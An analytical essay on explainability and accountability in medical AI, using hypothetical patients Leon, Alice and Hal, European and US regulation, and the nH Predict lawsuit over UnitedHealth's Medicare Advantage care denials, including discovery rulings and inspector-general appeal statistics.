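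Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical alternative called Justifiable AI. One model makes the recommendation, and a second, probably based on an LLM, writes one or more arguments for it and lists the values each depends on. Hal's argument might be that chemotherapy causes nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, which few people would accept for six extra months of life. Hal loves food and would find this a good reason, whether or not the first model used it. The doctor checks the medical facts in each argument, and the patient checks the values. Patients would not have to fill in a very long questionnaire beforehand, with answers that could go out of date if, for example, a patient learned that her daughter was pregnant.

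One objection is that patients will feel alienated from advice if they learn that it came from bad reasoning. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that some people have supported abolishing slavery for bad reasons, and this doesn't weaken anyone else's good reasons for supporting it. This reply is convincing if patients can check the good reasons for themselves. But in medicine those reasons often include a prediction, and Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the AI is reliable on factual matters.

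Their own example of Alice, whose granddaughter is due in six months, shows how an approximate explanation could mislead a patient. The model recommends palliative care, and the second program's explanation is that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make it moderately worse. Alice replies that six months is all she wants and chooses chemotherapy. But the explanation doesn't have to match the model's actual reason, which might have been that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. In that case, she would have rejected the advice after hearing an invented reason, when the real one might have changed her mind.

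Alice's doctor might notice the problem when he checks the facts, but the model is most useful when it predicts better than he can. Several alternative arguments would help, since one of them might mention the birth. It would be simpler to show Alice and her doctor the model's predicted survival with and without chemotherapy. She doesn't need to know how the model calculated those figures, but any argument she hears should be consistent with them. A model trained only to name the best treatment may not produce them, which is a good reason to prefer one that does.

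### What the patient wants to know

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that whether an explanation is good depends on what the person asking doesn't know and wants to know. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Passmore, an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the answer that all men are mortal. Similarly, a patient might ask why she needs a contrast agent for her ultrasound scan. A technician could accurately explain how the agent reflects sound waves, but that wouldn't help if she wanted to know which disease her doctor suspected.

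They expect patients to question AI advice for three main reasons:

- **Uncertainty.** The patient is about to make an important decision and wants to know how accurate the advice is and why the doctor relied on it.
- **Surprise.** The patient expected something else and wants to know why the evidence doesn't support it.
- **Suspicion.** The patient thinks something is wrong, perhaps because of who developed the system. She may need a way to challenge the result, such as a second opinion, more than an explanation.

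Explanation tools can supply part of some of these answers. Even then, the patient often gets what Ploug and Holm call a doubly simplified explanation, because the tool simplifies the model and the doctor then simplifies the tool's output.

They overstate one criticism, that most tools explain a system in general and not its output for one patient. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all explain individual outputs. Their point about surprise is stronger. A doctor making a diagnosis usually compares several possible explanations of the symptoms, so she can say why she rejected the others. The reasons that accompany an AI system's output often don't cover why the alternatives were rejected. If Leon asks why the software didn't recommend dialysis, a score for his age is little help unless his doctor also knows how the software rated dialysis.

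Leon originally asked whether his wish affected the recommendation. That question is also about the software, so a good argument for conservative management would not answer it. Muralidharan and colleagues would say that it matters less than whether the advice suits him, and they may be right for a single decision. But he may get advice from the same software next month about a stroke drug, and how far he should rely on it then depends partly on whether his wishes affect its advice at all.

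### In defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues think the critics hold explanations to too high a standard. Scientists learn from simplified models and thought experiments that are literally false, so an explanation need not copy a system's reasoning to be informative. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this has a functional understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its advice.

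This is a good reply to the claim that an approximation can only give false understanding, but many explanations fail the test it sets. The SHAP score for Leon's preference was −0.3 both in a system where his preference decided the recommendation and in one where it did not, so his doctor could not have used the score to predict what would happen if he changed his mind. An explanation meant to give functional understanding can leave out most of the calculation, but it has to let the doctor make that prediction correctly.

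Hatherley and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard. Patients rely on the reasons human experts give, even though those reasons often don't match the mental processes behind the experts' judgements and can be biased or inspire too much confidence. Adams (2023) answers a similar objection in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which argues for adding explicability to the four principles of principlism. He argues that people's social environments can explain their decisions even when their own accounts are inadequate. For example, we might understand a doctor's habit of recommending dialysis from where she trained.

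A defender could reply that something similar is possible for software. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", an idea from Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning. These describe how the developers designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with the clinicians who would use it. This information would help Ploug and Holm's suspicious patient, although a company's account of its own work needs independent checking.

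Another argument in the defence is that heat maps made radiologists more accurate in the lung-lesion trial, but better detection of lesions doesn't show that an explanation can justify a choice between treatments. Hatherley and colleagues also make the more modest claim that even if an explanation can't justify the system's output, it can give a clinician evidence to justify her own decision.

In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal to improve his organisation's technology and says there isn't enough money. That is true, and it is a good justification, but he really rejected the proposal because he was worried about his own role. If the money became available, he would still say no. They concede that insincere justifications like this can't reliably guide action.

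The same thing could happen to Leon. "We recommend conservative management because you want to be at home" gives him a good reason to accept the plan, and it encourages him to expect that the recommendation would change if his wishes did. But if the software doesn't use his wishes and his doctor simply repeats its advice, the recommendation would stay the same after he changed his mind.

### Explainability as a requirement

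Amann and colleagues go further and treat explainability as an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. They start from shared decision-making, in which the patient's priorities help determine the treatment. Nobody can tell whether or how an opaque system takes those priorities into account. A system designed to prolong survival may be wrong for someone who cares more about reducing suffering. They conclude that the patient, with the doctor's help, must be able to understand which variables matter and whether the system's goals and weighting match his own.

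That account of what Leon needs is convincing, but it doesn't show that current tools can provide it. Amann and colleagues accept that approximate explanations are generally less accurate than inherent ones, but expect some approximations to be valuable. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* also says doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, but calls existing approaches "somewhat unsatisfactory". Leon could learn some of what he needs without an explanation tool if the developers stated that the software ranks treatments by predicted survival.

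Amann and colleagues also suggest that an explainable system could aid conversation by simulating the effects of different treatments and helping the doctor find out what the patient wants. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations but recommend something similar. They describe a computer aid that lets parents and a neonatologist explore the risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby. Either kind of aid would let Leon and his doctor compare what might happen under each treatment.

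### Defending the decision to Leon

Suppose Leon's doctor agrees with the software's recommendation of conservative management. She gives him the veterans' figures, about 78 more days of life with dialysis but about 15 fewer days at home, and warns him that these are rough averages. Since he has told her he cares more about being at home than living longer, she recommends conservative management and offers to discuss it again if he changes his mind.

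This defence doesn't depend on why the software made its recommendation, so it would be just as good if the real cause was a hospital code. It meets both of Muralidharan and colleagues' conditions, and unlike the manager's excuse, it guides her actions, because she would recommend dialysis to Frank. Babic and colleagues would have no objection, since she hasn't used a post-hoc explanation. Amann and colleagues might still want to know how the software weighed Leon's wish, but in this case she and Leon have weighed it themselves.

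She should be careful about telling Leon that the software's recommendation matches hers. If the software doesn't take patients' wishes into account, the match is no evidence that the plan suits him. If she replaces the veterans' averages with the software's personal prediction for Leon, her argument would depend on the accuracy of that prediction, and good validation would support it better than a chart of the prediction's causes.

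### An option missing from the screen

In her defence, the doctor compares only the options she knows about. Suppose the software assesses three plans for Leon but displays only the two with the longest predicted survival. The figures below are invented and cover three years. In the last two columns, a day at home counts as 1 for both Leon and Frank, and a day in a facility counts as 0.1 for Leon and 0.5 for Frank, as before.

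| Plan | Days alive | Days at home | Value to Leon | Value to Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis three times a week | 700 | 520 | 538 | 610 |
| Dialysis twice a week | 670 | 525 | 539.5 | 597.5 |
| Conservative management (not displayed) | 620 | 535 | 543.5 | 577.5 |

Leon's doctor sees the first two plans and asks him what he wants. She recommends dialysis twice a week because it would give him five more days at home than the other plan, and he agrees. Everything she said is true, and he understands why this plan fits his values better than the other plan on the screen. But conservative management would have given him ten more days at home and spared him dialysis. Frank loses nothing, because the software removed the plan that suited him least.

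The decision fails Muralidharan and colleagues' first condition, but neither Leon nor his doctor can tell. Neither a faithful explanation of the two displayed predictions nor a program that wrote arguments for the recommended plan would reveal the problem. If the doctor replaced Leon's wishes with Frank's and ran the software again, the same two plans would appear. She would see that patients' wishes don't affect the list, but she still wouldn't know what was missing from it.

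Leon has lost some of his autonomy as well as ten days at home. Amann and colleagues argue that a patient is fully autonomous only if he has a range of meaningful options, and the software narrowed Leon's options before the conversation began. A careful discussion of the remaining plans might make things worse by persuading him that he had made the choice himself.

A kidney specialist would probably notice that conservative management was missing. A missing option is easier to overlook when there are many treatments and the doctor doesn't know them all, as can happen with cancer. Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Showing all three categories at least lets a doctor question what the software rejected.

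Software can't show a busy doctor every possible plan, but it could remove a plan only when another is at least as good in every respect patients might care about and better in at least one. That rule would keep all three plans in the table, because each one with fewer days alive has more days at home. It would remove a fourth plan that offered 610 days alive and 500 at home, since conservative management is better on both. Developers would still have to decide which respects to include, and a plan that looks worse on survival and time at home might spare a patient needles he dreads. The doctor should therefore be able to open the full list and see why the software removed each plan.

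## Have explanations helped to hold anyone accountable for medical AI?

Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision to a body that can examine the answer and impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or a hospital's review committee. Leon's doctor can defend her advice to him, but if her reasons are poor, she faces no consequences unless such a body gets involved.

Suppose Leon breaks his hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where therapists help him walk again. His insurer stops paying after 17 days because its software predicted that a patient like him would need that long. Several parties might want to hold someone accountable for this, and they need different information.

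| Party | What they need to find out |
|---|---|
| Leon | Whether the insurer had the right facts about him, and how he can challenge the decision |
| His doctor | Whether the prediction reflects what she has seen at the bedside |
| The hospital planning his discharge | Whether the software works for its patients, and who is responsible when it fails |
| A regulator | Whether the insurer wrongly refuses care to many people |
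| A court | Whether the insurer broke the law or its contract |

An explanation of Leon's 17 days might help him and his doctor, but a regulator needs evidence about many patients. A court may need to know what people did with the software's prediction.

### Fairness in rationing

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without understanding how the drugs worked, because good evidence that they worked was enough. Rueda and colleagues accept much of this when the aim is to get the most benefit from a limited supply, but they object that London's argument neglects procedural fairness, the idea that a fair result also depends on how people reached it. One version, which they take from Norman Daniels, requires those who ration care to act openly, publish their reasons and let others challenge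 and revise their decisions.

Rueda and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts death within 90 days of a liver transplant. Its developers can leave out a patient's occupation or address, but a combination of other inputs may reveal it, and nobody could then measure its effect on who gets the liver. A rejected patient may die, and if nobody can retrace the steps that led to the rejection, it is hard to say who was responsible. Rueda and colleagues also warn that if companies don't have to answer for their programs, they will have an incentive to make them increasingly hard to understand.

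The case for openness is strong, but Daniels's conditions apply mainly to the rule and the people who adopted it. A health service could publish the outcome its software predicts, the cut-off it uses and the procedure for appeals, even if a neural network makes the prediction. A readable formula doesn't guarantee fairness, as the UK's liver score showed. Feature attribution wouldn't settle the worry about occupation, because occupation isn't one of the network's inputs. Comparing the results of patients in different occupations would be a better test.

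Rueda and colleagues also report evidence that the public wouldn't insist on explanations. In one study, people who had to choose between accuracy and interpretability in systems for allocating scarce treatments tended to choose accuracy. Most members of citizens' juries made the same choice for kidney transplants, although they put explainability first in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues therefore allow opaque systems in some circumstances, for example when there are three livers and at most three compatible candidates, so every candidate can receive one.

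They also distinguish predictions from decisions, and say that people should remain responsible for the decisions. Much of the law on medical AI relies on the same distinction.

### European law

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 per cent chance of being cancer and displays a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she can't say. Ankolekar writes that the EU's AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking an explanation but does not specify what a meaningful explanation would contain.

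Article 13 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This information goes to the hospital rather than the patient.

Under Article 86, someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer because of certain decisions based on a high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations". But the article applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most medical AI instead counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that reads lung scans or recommends dialysis would therefore normally fall outside Article 86.

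Annex III does include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A patient refused care by a public authority may therefore have a better claim to an explanation than one who gets questionable treatment advice. The organisation has to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, but it might be able to do that by describing how its staff used a score, without saying how the software calculated it.

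Patients can also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. But Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation. A doctor usually makes the final decision, so the law may not treat it as automated. The doctor may have simply deferred to the software, in which case her account adds little.

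The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

### American rules

US law uses explanations mainly to decide which software to regulate. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on this condition, revised in January 2026, is for developers who want to know whether their product is exempt.

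This is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain. The FDA regulates software that doesn't meet the condition, and may examine how well it performs without giving patients any right to the reasons for its outputs. Software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for the exemption, however well its outputs are explained.

The test also gives developers a commercial reason to supply something that looks like a basis for each recommendation. A chart dividing a score between Leon's age and heart disease might look like one, but his doctor could review the recommendation more easily if she knew which outcome the software uses to rank treatments.

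A 2024 federal rule comes closer to requiring that sort of information. It obliged developers of certified health-record software to let users see standard facts about the predictive tools they supply, including their purpose, training data and test performance. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation programme. The disclosures covered a tool's general properties, so they would not have shown Leon how the tool handled his case.

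### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-documented attempt to hold a company accountable for a medical algorithm does not rely on any of these rules. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme for older people.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, hoping to represent a nationwide class of patients.

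The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. The company rejects this. Ross and Herman, who investigated the tool for the health news site STAT, quoted naviHealth as saying that the tool is only a guide for families and carers. UnitedHealth also says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court has not decided who is right.

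Judge John Tunheim found that federal law overrode several of the claims against UnitedHealth, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

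UnitedHealth then asked the court to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, into two parts. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge expected a split to cause delay and duplicate litigation.

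### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the plaintiffs could see a great deal of information, but not the inner workings of the tool.

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
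| Policies and staff training for skilled nursing claims, from 2017 onwards | Policies at types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use the tool |
| Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | General figures for the company's value and profits |
| Performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care | Disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

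The company also had to name the medical directors and care coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the company told the court it had reviewed more than 40,000 documents after the order.

A hypothetical comparison shows why the ordinary records matter. Two insurers use the same tool, and it predicts a 17-day stay for Leon at both. At the first, a doctor reads his notes, sees that he still can't climb stairs and extends his stay. At the second, staff can lose their jobs for letting patients stay longer than predicted, so the coordinator ends his coverage on day 17. A feature-attribution chart for the prediction would be identical at both insurers and could be perfectly faithful to the model. Only the second insurer has broken a promise that doctors will decide, and the evidence is in its personnel policies.

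The plaintiffs hope to prove that their insurer acted much like the second one. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. On a 20-day prediction, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Staff would have had more freedom in individual cases if the target applied to an average over many patients. The records that Elkins ordered could help to establish whether it applied to the average or to each stay.

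A related lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that software let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, an explanation attached to each claim would have made no difference, because nobody would have had time to read it. A log of how long each doctor spent on each claim would be far better evidence.

Technical explanations may still be useful in court. Elkins found that the tool's data and source code were not relevant to these contract claims, but such evidence could be essential in a lawsuit alleging that a tool discriminated against disabled patients or that its developers built it negligently. The plaintiffs will also receive documents on how nH Predict works in general, and these may matter.

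### Slow consequences

So far the plaintiffs have won access to evidence but no compensation. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Elkins expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, just over four years after they sued.

The plaintiffs now also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, that customers overpaid for their plans because they were promised a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs reply that it is too late to add this defence, and that they would need to investigate what the company had told the authorities. This theory of damages, too, depends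 much more on what UnitedHealth sold and delivered than on how nH Predict arrived at a number.

### Counting reversed denials

A regulator can find signs of a problem without explaining any algorithm. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed.

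NaviHealth handled half of all requests. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. On appeal, 97 per cent of its denials were reversed.

People are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a good case, so the 97 per cent figure shouldn't be read as an error rate for all denials. People have misread a similar figure in the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. Across all 19 insurers, 1,000 denials would have led to about 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 per cent of denials were wrong, and the share could be as high as 99 per cent because nobody re-examined the 820 that weren't appealed. But some reversals may have followed new information that the insurer didn't have at first.

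The HHS OIG findings are weak evidence about nH Predict because they concern admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's coverage ended during his stay, and HHS OIG does not mention the tool. A Senate investigation that Elkins cites is also weak evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company made other changes in those years too.

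The figures are still a good reason to investigate naviHealth's decisions, and they came from counting. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, and find out why denial rates vary so much. The administrators did not say whether they agreed.

### Information for an appeal

More than four-fifths of the denials in that review went unchallenged, so an explanation could be useful if it helped patients decide whether to appeal, but it would have to be simple. Ankolekar cites estimates that 22 to 58 per cent of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need, and warns that too much technical detail can make patients defer to the doctor. She suggests telling patients what the system recommends, the confidence level, where the system is known to perform badly and what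 the alternatives are, then checking that they understood.

For an appeal, Leon would also need the facts that the insurer relied on. Suppose the insurer recorded that he lives with his daughter, when he lives alone. He would notice the mistake in a plain list of inputs, without knowing how many days each one added to the prediction. A low attribution score might even discourage him from correcting the mistake, although an input with a low score can still change the result.

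The letter should also name the doctor who made the decision and give her own reasons for ending Leon's care on day 17. If she has none beyond the software's prediction, he has a strong argument that nobody reviewed his case.
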